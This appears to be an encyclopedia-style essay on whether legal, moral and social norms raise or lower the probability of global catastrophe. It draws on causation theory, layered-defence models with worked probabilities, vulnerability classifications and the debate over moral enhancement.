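# Whether norms and institutions can raise or lower the probability of catastrophe

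## What it means for a norm to change the probability of catastrophe

Laws, moral rules and social customs govern how people handle nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and other things that could kill a large part of humanity. Whether these rules make a global catastrophe less likely is a question for law, philosophy, economics and disaster research. They do not always do so. A rule can help cause a danger, or fail to stop one that a different rule would have stopped. Both are claims about probability, and nobody can test them until a few terms are defined.

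### Norms, institutions and catastrophes

Here, a norm is a rule that people in a group expect one another to follow. It may be legal, moral or social. The philosophers Setman and Kelly (2020) mention everyday rules that fit each kind: which side of the road to drive on (legal), not breaking promises (moral), and how close to stand to somebody in conversation (social).

These rules persist for different reasons. A legislature can repeal a law on a given date, but nobody has a simple way to change a social norm on purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out. The entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people comply with a social norm because they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to. If they lose those beliefs, they stop complying. For example, if a large band of thieves settled in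 an honest town, the townspeople would eventually stop expecting honesty from anyone and see no reason to be honest themselves. A moral norm, meaning a rule that a person has absorbed and follows unconditionally, would survive the thieves' arrival. But a safety custom among virologists, if it is only a custom, can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

An institution, such as a hospital, is a lasting system of rules, roles and organisations that makes, applies or enforces norms. Some theorists, including the economist Douglass North, count sets of rules alone as institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* treats norms as components of a larger structure of roles with tasks attached. That wider sense is more useful here, since a rule about reporting accidents does little until somebody has the job of reading the reports. The same entry separates an institution's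 formal rules from its culture, the informal attitudes that may include "sticking by one's mates come what may". A hospital can have a written duty to report errors and an unwritten norm against reporting colleagues, and staff may follow the unwritten one.

A catastrophic outcome is an event or process that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation on a global scale. An existential catastrophe is a catastrophic outcome that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a definition similar to the second in *The Precipice* (2020), where he describes an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*).

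In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives reasons for and against defining catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only when it is premature. And some outcomes would be about as bad without killing everyone, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Because the definition covers these outcomes too, anyone who claims that a norm makes catastrophe less likely has to say which outcome they mean. A powerful world government, for example, might lower the probability of nuclear war but raise the probability of permanent tyranny.

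Greaves also shows why the question should be about probability rather than what a norm happens to lead to. She imagines somebody who helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people are later born, and a century later this unforeseeably leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Helping the stranger did, in a sense, bring about the takeover, but nobody had any reason to think it made one more likely. A norm can likewise lead to catastrophe through bad luck, and a reckless rule can raise the odds of a catastrophe that, through good luck, never happens.

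### The comparison and its baseline

The effect of a norm N is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of N = P(catastrophe with N) − P(catastrophe under the baseline)

A norm's effect is the probability of catastrophe with the norm minus the probability without it, or with a different norm in its place. A positive result means the norm raises the probability. Both probabilities need the same time limit, say fifty years. Without a limit, the comparison tends to be uninformative, because even a very low annual risk, if it never falls, makes a catastrophe nearly certain eventually.

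Both probabilities must also be estimates of what would happen if people adopted the norm or did without it. Comparing accident rates in places with and without the rule is a poor substitute. Nuclear reactors have more safety rules than libraries and can cause far worse disasters, but the rules don't cause that difference in danger.

Whether a norm raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe can depend on the baseline. Suppose a country's laboratories work on dangerous pathogens, and N requires each laboratory to write its own safety plan. The probability that an escaped pathogen causes a catastrophe within fifty years is 10 in 100,000 with no rule, 8 in 100,000 with N, and 3 in 100,000 with a better rule that sends outside inspectors into every laboratory. N lowers the probability by 2 in 100,000 compared with no rule, but raises it by 5 in 100,000 compared with inspection. A defender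 and a critic of N could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether N is dangerous, because they use different baselines.

The appropriate baseline depends on what would otherwise have happened. If legislators dropped an inspection bill because the safety plans looked like enough, the plans should be compared with inspection, and they did harm. If no such bill could have passed, the plans helped. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) warns that governments without the will for costly reform may seize on a simple fix as "symbolic action", and that success against one danger may give later policy-makers a false sense of security.

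### Existence, content, obedience and enforcement

"The norm failed" can mean at least four different things, because a norm's existence, its content, how far people obey it and how others enforce it can each affect the probability of catastrophe.

A norm can change behaviour even when hardly anyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the anthropologist Turnbull's report that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. There was almost no sharing, yet the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone. A duty to report hazards could similarly lead a laboratory manager to stop looking for them, because she would have to report any she found.

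A norm can last even when what it tells people to do is harmful. Bicchieri gives the example of corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse. We therefore cannot infer from a norm's age that it keeps anyone safe.

How widely a norm must be obeyed to prevent a catastrophe depends on how many people it takes to cause one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), distinguish risks that a few people can trigger, such as the release of an engineered virus, from risks that arise from the actions of very many, such as climate change. If 99 percent of people obeyed a norm against burning fossil fuels, most of the harm would go away. The same level of obedience to a norm against releasing a deadly virus, among those able to build one, may leave most of the danger in place, because the remaining 1 percent are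 likely to include the people who meant to release it.

Enforcement can increase or reduce safety. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect prevention to improve when creating or hiding a catastrophic risk becomes more blameworthy. But they add that blame often leads people to hide what went wrong, which can create or worsen a risk. Stricter enforcement is also the wrong remedy when a rule's content is bad, because punishment can sustain the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Abbink and colleagues in which players who punished one another kept inefficient norms in place.

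### Where a norm can act

Disaster researchers divide a risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the source of harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard. Buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability, and their position in an earthquake zone exposes them. Liu and colleagues carry this scheme over to existential risk and write it as a product:

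existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They attach no numbers or units to the three terms, so the formula is a way of looking for causes and not a means of calculating anything. What it gets right is that a large hazard may do little to a robust society, while a modest one may bring down a fragile society. Norms can act on each term. A ban on a weapon removes a hazard, and a building code reduces a vulnerability. Rules and public spending can also increase exposure: after Hurricane Katrina the US government gave people incentives to return to New Orleans and spent billions on rebuilding it, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even behind better defences. Liu and colleagues do not blame the residents of such places. People choose exposure for the sake of history, identity or a living, and a norm that serves those ends well can still be a bad one for survival. (The authors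 also sort vulnerabilities by whether they come from omission, negligence or intention, which matters more for blame than for measurement.)

Many norms are too far removed from any particular hazard to fit the scheme neatly, and Ord's terms "risk factor" and "security factor" suit them better. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being such a catastrophe itself, and a security factor is a condition that lowers it. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war need not end humanity, but it could make nuclear war, reckless weapons programmes and failures of cooperation more likely, and he thinks it might contribute as much existential risk as all natural hazards together. One can measure a factor by the percentage points it adds to or subtracts from the total risk, the same unit used for the effect of N above.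 At least in principle, this puts a norm against war and a norm about laboratory ventilation on the same scale.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, to illustrate how a risk factor works. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where the planes collided, and the congestion ruled out the usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack indirectly made a collision more likely by disabling this defence.

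### Three layers of defence

Their own model is based on that way of thinking about what protects people and what weakens the protection. It has three defence layers. Prevention lowers the probability that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the probability that one that has started grows to global scale. Resilience lowers the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Laboratory safety rules belong mainly to prevention, duties to notify other countries of an outbreak to response, and food reserves and self-sufficient communities to resilience. The boundaries are loose, and one measure may serve several layers.

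The probability p that a given risk causes extinction within some period is then

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it gets past response once prevention has failed, and e the probability that it gets past resilience once the other two have failed. Halving any of the three halves p. For this reason the authors advise comparing relative changes: the question is which figure one can halve most often for a given sum of money. With a large asteroid strike, g is close to 1 and hard to lower, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids or to securing food.

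The advice holds when the other two figures do not change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state that they left interactions between layers out of the analysis. They give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might strengthen response but weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, describes a similar problem. Good governance, self-sufficiency, isolation and decentralisation recur as protective factors in the literature it reviews, but many of them are in tension with one another.

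Interactions of this kind can determine whether a norm raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe. In a hypothetical country with no special rule, prevention fails with probability 0.1, response with probability 0.2 and resilience with probability 0.05. The government then makes laboratory directors criminally liable for any escape of a pathogen. Directors take more care, which halves the probability of an escape. But a director whose laboratory does leak now has a strong reason to conceal it, so the health authorities learn of the outbreak weeks late, and the probability that response fails rises to 0.5.

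| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails (c) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Response fails, given a failure of prevention (g) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Resilience fails, given both earlier failures (e) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Extinction (p) | 0.001 | 0.00125 |

The rule has raised the probability of extinction by a quarter, and the probability of any global catastrophe, c × g, by the same proportion, from 0.02 to 0.025. Anyone who judged the rule by counting escapes would still call it a success, because it halves c. For the same reason, it does harm whenever it more than doubles g × e, which, with e fixed, happens when g rises above 0.4.

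Liability can still lower p. If the same law spared directors who reported a leak within hours, g might rise only to 0.3, and p would fall to 0.00075, below where it started. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw a related conclusion from cases of concealment, that accountability has to be effectively enforceable.

### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Nobody can check figures like these against historical frequencies, because no global catastrophe of the relevant kind has been observed. Even one or two would not have helped much. Distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.00125 by frequency alone, at the usual statistical standards, would take roughly 280,000 independent histories with the rule and as many without it. The shortage of data is worst for the threats that norms can affect most. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, finds fairly robust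 data on threats outside human control, such as asteroids, but far greater uncertainty about the threats that people create.

Researchers therefore work on parts of the product. Records of smaller accidents give real frequencies, but mainly for c, and only from histories that left survivors to record them. Experimenters can change one rule and hold everything else fixed, but their volunteers stand to lose only small sums. A formal model determines the sign of the effect only after someone supplies the jump in g from 0.2 to 0.5, and that jump is in dispute. Experts can estimate p directly, but there has been no series of catastrophes against which to check their estimates. A case for or against a norm has to combine results from several of these methods, and its weakest step is usually the inference from a small, recoverable failure to a global one.

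## When a norm causes a catastrophe and when it fails to prevent one

People who blame the rules for a disaster may mean that a norm helped cause it by requiring, rewarding or permitting the dangerous conduct, or by forbidding a safeguard (the causal account). Or they may mean that the rule that would have stopped the disaster did not exist, covered too little or went unenforced (the omission account).

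Suppose a laboratory studies a virus that could start a pandemic. Its funder requires it to publish its methods in full, including a method for making the virus spread more easily (the publication rule). An alarm sounds when the virus gets into the air ducts, so that staff can seal the building. A town noise ordinance now makes the laboratory switch the alarm off at night, because it woke the neighbours too often (the alarm rule). The laboratory also sends samples to researchers who ask for them, and no rule requires anyone to check who is asking (the missing screening rule).

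The publication rule fits the causal account, since a reader could follow the published method and release the result. The missing screening rule fits the omission account. The alarm rule is harder to classify because the ordinance exists and people obey it, but its only effect is to remove a defence.

### Causes that raise the probability

On one simple view, a cause is whatever makes its effect more probable, so a norm causes catastrophe whenever the probability is higher with it than under the baseline. Suppose the probability that the laboratory starts a pandemic within fifty years is 5 in 100,000 as things stand. Dropping the publication rule, repealing the alarm rule, or adopting a screening rule would each lower it to 3 in 100,000. On this view, the publication rule, the alarm rule, and the lack of a screening rule are all causes of the danger, and to the same degree.

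The view works less well for identifying what caused a pandemic after it has happened. Suppose that before the funder made its publication rule, staff explained the method to anyone who visited, which was even more dangerous. The rule then lowered the probability of a pandemic. But if somebody reads the paper and starts one, the rule still contributed to it.

Philosophers have no agreed definition that covers both uses. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews six families of theory, including conditional probability, and concludes that none fully analyses causation in other terms. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is one causal relation to analyse. He thinks philosophers should describe the many ways events can be connected.

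### Production and dependence

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, distinguishes two ways a cause can be connected to an effect. An effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. A cause produces an effect if it helps to generate the effect through a chain of events. Dependence and production usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

A cause can produce an effect that does not depend on it if a backup would have produced the same effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Similarly, the publication rule could produce a pandemic that did not depend on it if a rival laboratory was about to publish the same method.

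Hall's example of dependence without production is a bombing raid. Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy is her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the fight took place hundreds of miles away, Suzy never knew about it, and nothing passed from it to her or her plane. Hall calls this double prevention because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The alarm rule works the same way, since the ordinance prevents the warning that would have prevented the escape.

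Hall shows that several principles that seem obvious for production fail for dependence. Production requires an unbroken chain in space and time, but the bombing depended on Billy's shot without any such chain. The process connecting two events also settles whether one produced the other, whereas remote facts can affect whether one depends on the other. If the enemy's headquarters had been about to call the fighter home, Billy's shot would have made no difference, even though the shot and the bombing would have been exactly the same. Likewise, if the laboratory's night guard sleeps through every alarm, the ordinance adds nothing to the danger.

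The failure that matters most for judging norms concerns chains of causes. If A produces B and B produces C, then A helps to produce C, but C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In Hall's example, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter pilot who would not have been in the air if his alarm clock had not woken him. Billy's shot depends on the alarm clock and the bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet nobody would say that the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing.

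Suppose the town would not have passed the ordinance if the laboratory had not installed an alarm, and that because of the ordinance, nobody hears the alarm on the night the virus escapes. If dependence carried over from each link to the next, installing the alarm would be a cause of the pandemic. That is absurd, since the virus would also have escaped without an alarm. Histories of regulation often take this form (without the scandal, no statute; without the statute, no loophole; without the loophole, no disaster). Even if every link is true, the history does not establish that the disaster depended on the scandal. To establish that, one has to ask directly whether the disaster would have happened without the scandal.

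### Safeguards in use and safeguards on standby

In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) argues that double prevention is causation in the full sense when it interrupts something that is already preventing an outcome, but not when it blocks the preventer before it has begun. Pulling a gun's trigger is an example of interrupting, because it moves a catch that has been holding back a spring and so stops the catch from preventing the shot. Nobody doubts that pulling the trigger causes the shot. An example of blocking is when the enemy fighter goes down before it reaches the bomber.

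The alarm rule does not cause the pandemic by his test, because the alarm was on standby and was not holding anything back when the staff switched it off. If a rule for saving electricity made the laboratory turn off the fans that keep contaminated air from flowing out, that rule would be a cause, because the fans were already holding the virus in.

Skow defends his distinction partly by arguing that it sorts the standard examples correctly, and that Hall's difficulties with distance and chains of causes arise only in blocking cases. A catch has to touch the spring it holds back, whereas a fighter can go down anywhere. He concedes that this is not a proof.

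Even if Skow is right, a standby safeguard may be worth as much as one in use, and whoever disables it may be just as much to blame. Skow discusses the real case of Judge Tally, who learned that a telegram was on its way to warn a man of his killers and sent another telling the operator not to deliver it. By Skow's test this was blocking, so the judge did not cause the death, but that hardly seems to make him less blameworthy.

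Conversely, Skow classes turning off a hopelessly ill patient's life support as a cause of death, but suggests that it may be morally equivalent to letting the patient die. For this to hold, the doctor must only return the patient to the state they would have been in without the machines, and it must have been permissible never to provide them. A government that repeals a safety rule can similarly argue that it only restored the earlier position, but this defence works only if the government was free not to make the rule in the first place.

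### Whether absences can be causes

In the case of the missing screening rule, nobody switched anything off. Some philosophers hold that an absence can't be a cause, either because causes are events and an absence isn't one, or because a cause must pass something such as energy to its effect. Hall answers that absences are causes only in the sense that effects depend on them. To say that the lack of a screening rule caused a pandemic is to say that there would have been no pandemic with such a rule, which doesn't require the lack to be an event.

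But if dependence is enough for causation, far too many absences count as causes. Sarah McGrath's *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002) illustrates this with a house plant. Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. If Carlos had watered it, the plant would have lived. So if Barry's omission caused the death because the death depended on it, Carlos's omission did too, and so did everyone else's. A pandemic that depends on the lack of a screening rule likewise depends on the lack of a law closing all laboratories, the lack of a postal strike, and the fact that nobody stole the sample that morning.

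One response, which McGrath attributes to the philosophers David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett, is that all these absences are causes but most are too dull to mention. She replies that Alice, if asked, would sincerely deny that Carlos's omission caused the death. Helen Beebee proposes that no absence is a cause, and that people mistake explanations for causes. McGrath objects that on Beebee's account of explanation, Carlos's omission explains the death just as well as Barry's does.

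She then looks for a feature that Barry's omission has and Carlos's lacks. A person's omission can be a cause even if someone else was more likely to save the plant. Suppose Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water it because he likes to see plants die. He was very unlikely to do it, less likely than a passing neighbour, yet his omission is still a cause. (The same applies to a legislature that would never have passed a screening law. That fact matters in choosing a baseline, but it doesn't excuse the legislature.) The omitted act also need not be one that somebody morally ought to have done, since an alarm clock has no moral duties but can make its owner late by failing to ring.

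McGrath proposes that an omission is a cause if the missing act would have prevented the outcome and it would have been normal for the act to do so. "Normal" means what is supposed to happen by some standard, and the standard varies. People are supposed to keep promises, clocks are supposed to ring at the set time, and hearts are supposed to pump blood. Barry, unlike Carlos, was supposed to water the plant.

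The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, reached a similar idea while repairing a mathematical definition of causation. He and Hitchcock developed it in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They rank possible situations by how normal they are. Roughly, a factor counts as a cause if there is an alternative situation, at least as normal as what really happened, in which the factor is different and the effect doesn't occur. A world in which Barry keeps his promise is normal enough to count, but one in which Carlos flies in with a watering can is not. Causes can also differ in degree, since a factor counts more strongly as a cause the more normal the best alternative is.

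Both proposals rely on departures from the normal, but some absences seem to be causes without being departures from anything. *Absence and Abnormality* treats double-prevention mechanisms as counterexamples to such approaches. Skow gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, in which a protein keeps the genes for digesting lactose switched off until lactose disables it. A healthy bacterium is then supposed to lack this repression, yet the absence still seems to help cause the genes to work.

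### Which norm required the lawmaker to act?

The appeal to normality is harder to apply to a missing law than to a broken promise. By this test, the lack of a screening rule caused the pandemic only if somebody was supposed to make such a rule. So there must be a further norm that required the lawmaker to make it.

A treaty or constitution sometimes obliges the legislature to control access to dangerous pathogens, and then its failure to do so resembles Barry's. Where no legal duty exists, one could compare the country's conduct with common practice elsewhere, but a new technology has no common practice. Worse, this standard makes a country's neglect less of a cause the more widely other countries share it. If no country screened orders, no country's failure to do so would be abnormal.

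If a legislature's function is to protect the public, as a heart's is to pump blood, then too many missing laws count as causes of the pandemic. A law closing every laboratory would also have protected the public from it, and so would a ban on parcels. Unless we can say which protective laws a legislature owes its people, all the absences that the appeal to normality was meant to exclude will count as causes again.

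On a narrower view, a lawmaker's responsibility for failing to prevent a catastrophe depends on what it has already done. The lawyer Stuart Babcock argues that criminal liability for an omission arises, and should arise, only from a person's earlier acts that were causes of the harm. The recognised sources of a duty to act that he reviews include taking someone into one's care and creating a danger. He writes about individuals, but the idea applies fairly well to governments. A government that licensed and paid for the laboratory helped to create the danger and has a duty to contain it, while a government that had nothing to do with it may have no such duty.

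The appeal to normality is therefore strongest when a rule exists but officials don't enforce it, because a particular inspector was supposed to check, and weakest when nobody has yet thought of making a rule. Anyone who says that a lack of regulation caused a disaster is claiming that somebody had a duty to regulate, and has to argue for that separately.

### Responsibility without causation

In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio (2004) argues that someone can also be responsible for an outcome that no act or omission of theirs caused. In her example, a chemical leak is about to cause an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to talk. Each knows what to do but decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

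Sartorio holds that each worker is responsible for the explosion, since otherwise each would escape responsibility just because the other had also behaved badly. But she argues that neither worker's omission caused it. To show this, she changes the case so that a machine controls the second button, and it jams. The first worker's failure to press now makes no difference, just as a bystander's refusal to save a drowning child makes no difference if unseen sharks would have stopped the rescue. If such failures counted as causes, she argues, almost any omission would count as a cause of almost anything that follows. And whether the worker caused the explosion can't depend on whether a person or a machine was in the other room, so she concludes that the worker did not cause it in the original case either.

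The leak and the joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion. That failure occurs whenever at least one button is not pressed, and each worker is responsible for it. Sartorio concludes that people can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it, as long as they are responsible for something that did.

Her argument depends partly on which theory of causation one accepts. She notes that if a cause is anything sufficient for its effect in the circumstances, each worker's failure probably counts as a cause, whether or not the button is jammed. Someone who takes that view needs another way to exclude irrelevant omissions.

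Her example closely resembles a problem with international rules. Suppose the man who wants the virus can order it from a laboratory in either of two countries, so screening helps only if both countries require it. The probability of a pandemic is 3 in 100,000 if both require it and 5 in 100,000 otherwise. If neither country acts, each government can truthfully say that its own rule would have changed nothing. Both are still responsible, on Sartorio's view.

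Before the two governments decide, however, neither can treat its own rule as useless. If the other country has a probability q of screening, regardless of what the first does, the first country's screening rule lowers the probability of a pandemic by q × 2 in 100,000. This is 1 in 100,000 if q is one half.

### A classification of vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues build a similar distinction into their account of existential risk. They sort vulnerabilities into four categories. They link passive vulnerability to the legal idea of omission, active vulnerability to negligence, and intentional vulnerability to intention. The fourth, ontological vulnerability, comes from existing as human beings in this universe. They divide the passive and active categories further into three kinds. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure, institutional ones come from direction and coordination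 at the top, and cultural ones come from how people in general behave.

| Category | Division | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | None | Shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living; need for constant supplies of food, water, air and light; dependence on the present laws of physics; ageing |
| Passive (omission) | Built | No warning system for supervolcanoes; no asteroid defence |
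| | Institutional | No effective global institutions or crisis management; no global coordination on existential risks; too little public investment in refuges or in food sources for a volcanic winter |
| | Cultural | A public habit of dismissing disaster scenarios; no widely shared concepts for talking about existential vulnerability |
| Active (negligence) | Built | Security flaws in computer chips used everywhere; climate engineering that would backfire if it stopped; centralised, uniform power grids that a solar flare could disable; worldwide reliance on the same crop varieties |
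| | Institutional | Narrow bureaucratic interests and perverse incentives; dependence on global markets; overconfidence in predicting risks, especially rare and extreme ones |
| | Cultural | Customs that help diseases such as Ebola to spread; distrust of authorities that hampers disaster response; norms that favour large families and unsustainable population growth; global diets that depend on monocultures; growing worldwide uniformity of practices and ideas |
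| Intentional | None | Misaligned "apocalyptic" AI; nuclear forces ready to launch on fallible warnings; software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret for their own use; people or groups who want humanity to end |

They classify exposure similarly, as ontological, indirect, direct or intentional, and ask whether human society or the natural environment is at risk. For example, overfishing is an indirect exposure of nature, and keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence is an intentional exposure. They think law can do almost nothing about ontological vulnerabilities, and more about each category below them in the table.

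The active cultural row shows most clearly how a social norm can itself be a weakness, even when no law is involved. Other entries fit their categories less well. For example, people may build a misaligned AI without wanting it to be misaligned, so calling the vulnerability intentional is odd.

Liu and colleagues call the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability "admittedly thin", and say that recklessness may distinguish the two. In their account, active vulnerability can include failing to coordinate against a known risk such as climate change. Passive vulnerability consists of failures that keep people from learning about risks at all, such as an unwillingness to fund research into unknown dangers. But a failure to coordinate is an omission in either case, and their table lists a lack of coordination on existential risks as passive.

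The missing screening rule would be a passive vulnerability if ministers had never looked into who was ordering samples. It would become an active one on the day an adviser told them and they did nothing, even though the danger would be the same and only the ministers' knowledge would have changed.

### What depends on the distinction

Blame depends to some extent on whether a norm caused a catastrophe or failed to prevent one. Many people think causing a harm is worse than allowing one, though moral philosophers dispute this. Even those who reject this view need to know what a person was supposed to do before they can blame her for not doing it. The funder is answerable for the publication rule because it wrote the rule, but a critic who wants to blame someone for the missing screening rule first has to find someone whose job it was to write one.

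Criminal courts usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent harm only if they had a duty to act. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) describes the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome, but that one person's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another person of causal responsibility for it. If so, a man who releases the virus can't defend himself by pointing out that nobody screened his order. Stark thinks Simester still has to explain why the law should treat omissions as causes at all, rather than as a separate ground for responsibility.

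Whether someone legally caused a harm may depend on a norm, even when that person clearly acted rather than failed to act. Hughes, an uninsured driver in the UK, was driving safely when a car on the wrong side of the road hit his, killing the other driver. He was convicted of causing death by driving while uninsured. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction, holding that causing a death by driving requires some element of fault in the control of the car. A court's finding that a laboratory did not cause an outbreak may therefore mean only that the laboratory did nothing wrong, and may be little evidence of whether the outbreak would have happened without it.

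The remedy depends on whether a norm causes a catastrophe or fails to prevent one. The funder can end the danger from the publication rule by withdrawing it, at least for methods not yet in print. After the noise ordinance is repealed, somebody must also switch the alarm back on and check that the guard is awake. If there is no rule, somebody must draft one, fund it and provide staff to apply it. If nobody enforces an existing screening rule, a second rule will probably go unenforced too, and the money would be better spent on inspectors.

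New rules can also do harm. Liu and colleagues use the medical term "iatrogenesis", meaning complications caused by a healer, for attempts to reduce one vulnerability that create another. If a law meant to fill a gap makes screening slow and expensive, honest researchers may start exchanging samples privately, where nobody keeps a record, and the law would then have created a new risk.

None of this affects the size of the change in probability. Each of the laboratory's three problems adds 2 in 100,000, whether it produces a pandemic, removes a defence or leaves a gap. Measuring an omission takes more care, because "no screening rule" describes the present situation but not the alternative to compare it with. A rule that checks names against a list of known terrorists and a rule that requires a licence for every order would give different figures, so a critic has to say which rule is missing.

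Hall argues that rational decisions are based on dependence, not production. He imagines a poor player who cares only that her team wins. The team will certainly win if she stays on the bench and will probably lose if she plays. Playing would give her a chance to help produce a victory, but she should plainly stay on the bench. Production matters only to someone who cares about her own part in the result. An official with money to fix just one of the laboratory's problems could have this kind of reason to choose a rule she wrote herself. If she cares only about preventing a pandemic, she should choose whichever problem is cheapest to fix.

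## Arguments that ordinary moral and social norms leave large risks unchecked

If people are to blame for failing to act only when a norm required them to act, then many dangers will be nobody's fault under a morality that requires very little. Several philosophers think this roughly describes the world, and that people can follow the accepted rules and still bring about a catastrophe. They disagree about what to add to the rules, and some of their critics think the additions would be more dangerous than leaving the rules as they are.

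### A morality for small groups

In *Unfit for the future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) start from human evolution. For most of the past 150,000 years or so, people lived in close-knit groups of at most about 150. With simple tools, killing someone was much easier than saving a life, so a morality that mainly forbade harming members of the group protected people fairly well.

They argue that people still have this morality and that several of its features matter for large risks. Causing harm seems worse than failing to provide a benefit. People feel responsible for an outcome to the extent that they think they caused it, so they feel less responsible when they act along with many others. They care most about the near future and about people who are close or similar to them, and they mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

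Technology has enabled people to jointly cause great harm to people far away and in the future. A commuter's exhaust fumes mix with those of billions of others and do most of their damage late in the century, largely to strangers in poor countries. The commuter has attacked nobody and broken no promise, so she can satisfy common-sense morality completely while helping to cause a disaster.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) use the example of herdsmen who share a pasture and will all starve unless nearly all of them graze fewer cattle. In a small village, one man's restraint might decide the outcome, and his neighbours can see whether he cheats. Persson and Savulescu argue that in a very large group his effect becomes negligible, so neither self-interest nor altruism gives him a reason to hold back. Only a sense of fairness does, and that is weak among strangers.

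The claim about altruism is doubtful. Suppose the emissions of ten million drivers together cause 10,000 deaths. Each driver then accounts, on average, for a thousandth of a death, even if nobody could trace it. An altruistic driver who knew this would have a reason to drive less. If she doesn't drive less, it may be because she doesn't know the figure.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that people can be responsible for an outcome they did not help cause. In their example, 100 people vote on whether a machine should kill a man. The machine shuffles the votes and counts them until it finds 51 on one side. Seventy-five people vote for death, so 24 of their votes are never counted and play no part in killing him. Persson and Savulescu hold that all 75 voters are equally responsible, because responsibility depends on what people intend and believe. This goes further than Sartorio, who thinks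 people must at least be responsible for something that did cause the outcome. If Persson and Savulescu are right, no herdsman can excuse himself by saying that his own cattle made no difference. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they accept that a morality revised to suit present conditions would be much more demanding.

Some who argue that ordinary norms leave large risks unchecked don't expect democracy to make up for the weakness of individual morality. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which says that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a bias towards the near future makes each voter right only 49 percent of the time, the majority is almost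 certainly wrong. Both results hold only if voters make their mistakes independently, and people who follow the same few news outlets don't.

These claims are largely empirical, and psychologists can test some of them, such as whether people neglect the distant future or feel less responsible in a crowd. It is harder to show that these tendencies determine what whole societies do, and Savulescu and Persson support that claim mainly with examples and evolutionary reasoning. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) cites contrary evidence. Surveys find strong public support for action against climate catastrophe and little support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping reforms. However, people can tell a pollster they support climate action without giving anything up, so the surveys don't settle whether voters would accept the sacrifices.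 *The Tragedy of Biomedical Moral Enhancement* (Schlag 2016) adds that the story of the herdsmen makes climate catastrophe look unavoidable, which makes the case for changing human nature seem stronger.

### Moral enhancement and its critics

Savulescu and Persson propose moral enhancement as a remedy, which means strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. Moral education is one way to do this, but they think it has had only modest success in more than two thousand years. They therefore want research into supplementing education with drugs, genetic changes and devices that act on the brain.

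They concede that research on the treatments has barely begun and may not succeed in time, or at all, and that the people who develop and choose the treatments would need them too. This second problem may be worse than they allow, since voters too short-sighted to accept a petrol tax seem unlikely to accept a drug that would make them support it.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), among the best-known replies, John Harris objects that people must be free to do wrong if doing right is to be a virtue. He also doubts that anyone can target moral motives reliably, and puts more trust in education and in improving people's general ability to reason. These are objections to moral enhancement as a remedy, and even if they are right, common-sense morality may still demand too little. The objection about freedom also applies only to treatments that make wrongdoing impossible or nearly so,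 since we don't usually think that people born kind are less free than people born cruel.

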